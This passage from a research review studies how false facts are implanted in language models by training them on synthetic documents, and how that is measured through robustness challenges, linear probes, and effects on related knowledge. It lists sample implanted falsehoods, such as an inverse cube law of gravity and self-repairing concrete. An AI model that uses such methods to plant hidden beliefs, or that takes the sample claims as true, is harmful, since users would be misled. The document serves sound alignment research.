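The second part of belief depth is robustness. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had learned something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text based on the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, and AlphaEdit's edits did not hold up either. Models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the model arguing against them.

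The researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3 32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Letting it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently reduce its agreement with them. In one case, it wrote that recipes commonly recommend 350°F but still chose 450°F.

Very implausible facts were less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. So training had not replaced the old law everywhere, and which version the model used depended on the prompt.

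The third part is internal similarity. The researchers trained linear probes to distinguish true from false statements about general knowledge, then applied them to the implanted facts. For most facts, the probes classified the false version as true and the original as false, both after prompting and after training on documents. Since prompted models often stopped asserting the same facts when challenged, this result alone is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

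In a stricter test, the researchers searched for any direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and also included 20 topics they had left untouched. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The table shows the results for facts implanted by training the model on documents.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the probe detect it? |
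|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Never |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The probe may detect a fact even when the model does not treat it as false. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have been responding to those words. Still, its detections fit the model's behaviour, since the facts that conflict most with the rest of the model's knowledge are also the least stable.

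### Whether the rest of the model's knowledge follows

Training on documents is the only lasting method here with good evidence that a false fact affects many other answers. How the effect spreads is less clear. The documents also describe the false fact's consequences, so the model may have learned many of them directly. Consistent with this, Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents worked better than paraphrases of the original description. But some effects reached further. For example, training on the false law of gravity also changed estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

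Two other studies suggest that the spread is uneven. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to measure how strongly a model represents related statements as true. For example, training on the discovery of a new planet should also make the model represent changes to astronomy textbooks as more likely. In a model with 3 billion parameters, training shifted related statements in the expected direction, but also shifted unrelated ones. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it left unrelated statements mostly unchanged, but did not always shift the related ones much. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports a similar limit for political views. Training on liberal or conservative conversations had less effect on questions further from the training topics, although it still influenced a separate task that measured gender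 bias.

Synthetic documents can also affect what a model learns later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles the models were meant to follow, before the usual training in good behaviour. Two models that then received identical training could end up with different values, depending on which principles their documents described. The documents evidently changed how the models generalised from new examples, and did not just add answers. But the study concerns values, so it does not show that a false fact about the world would have the same influence.

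*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that language models have collections of belief-like tendencies instead of clear-cut beliefs. The results for gravity fit this description well and count against the idea that training on documents edits one connected model of the world, at least when the new fact contradicts much of what the model has learned. For plausible facts, the evidence is compatible with either a connected change or a large set of consistent answers.

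Researchers could separate these possibilities by choosing a consequence of the false fact and removing every mention of that consequence from the documents. If the model still inferred that bakeries need sturdier ovens, they could use the Jacobian lens to look for the false temperature in its activations as it worked out the answer. Swapping 450 back to 350 should then change the answer too, which would show that the model had used the implanted fact to reach a conclusion it had never read.
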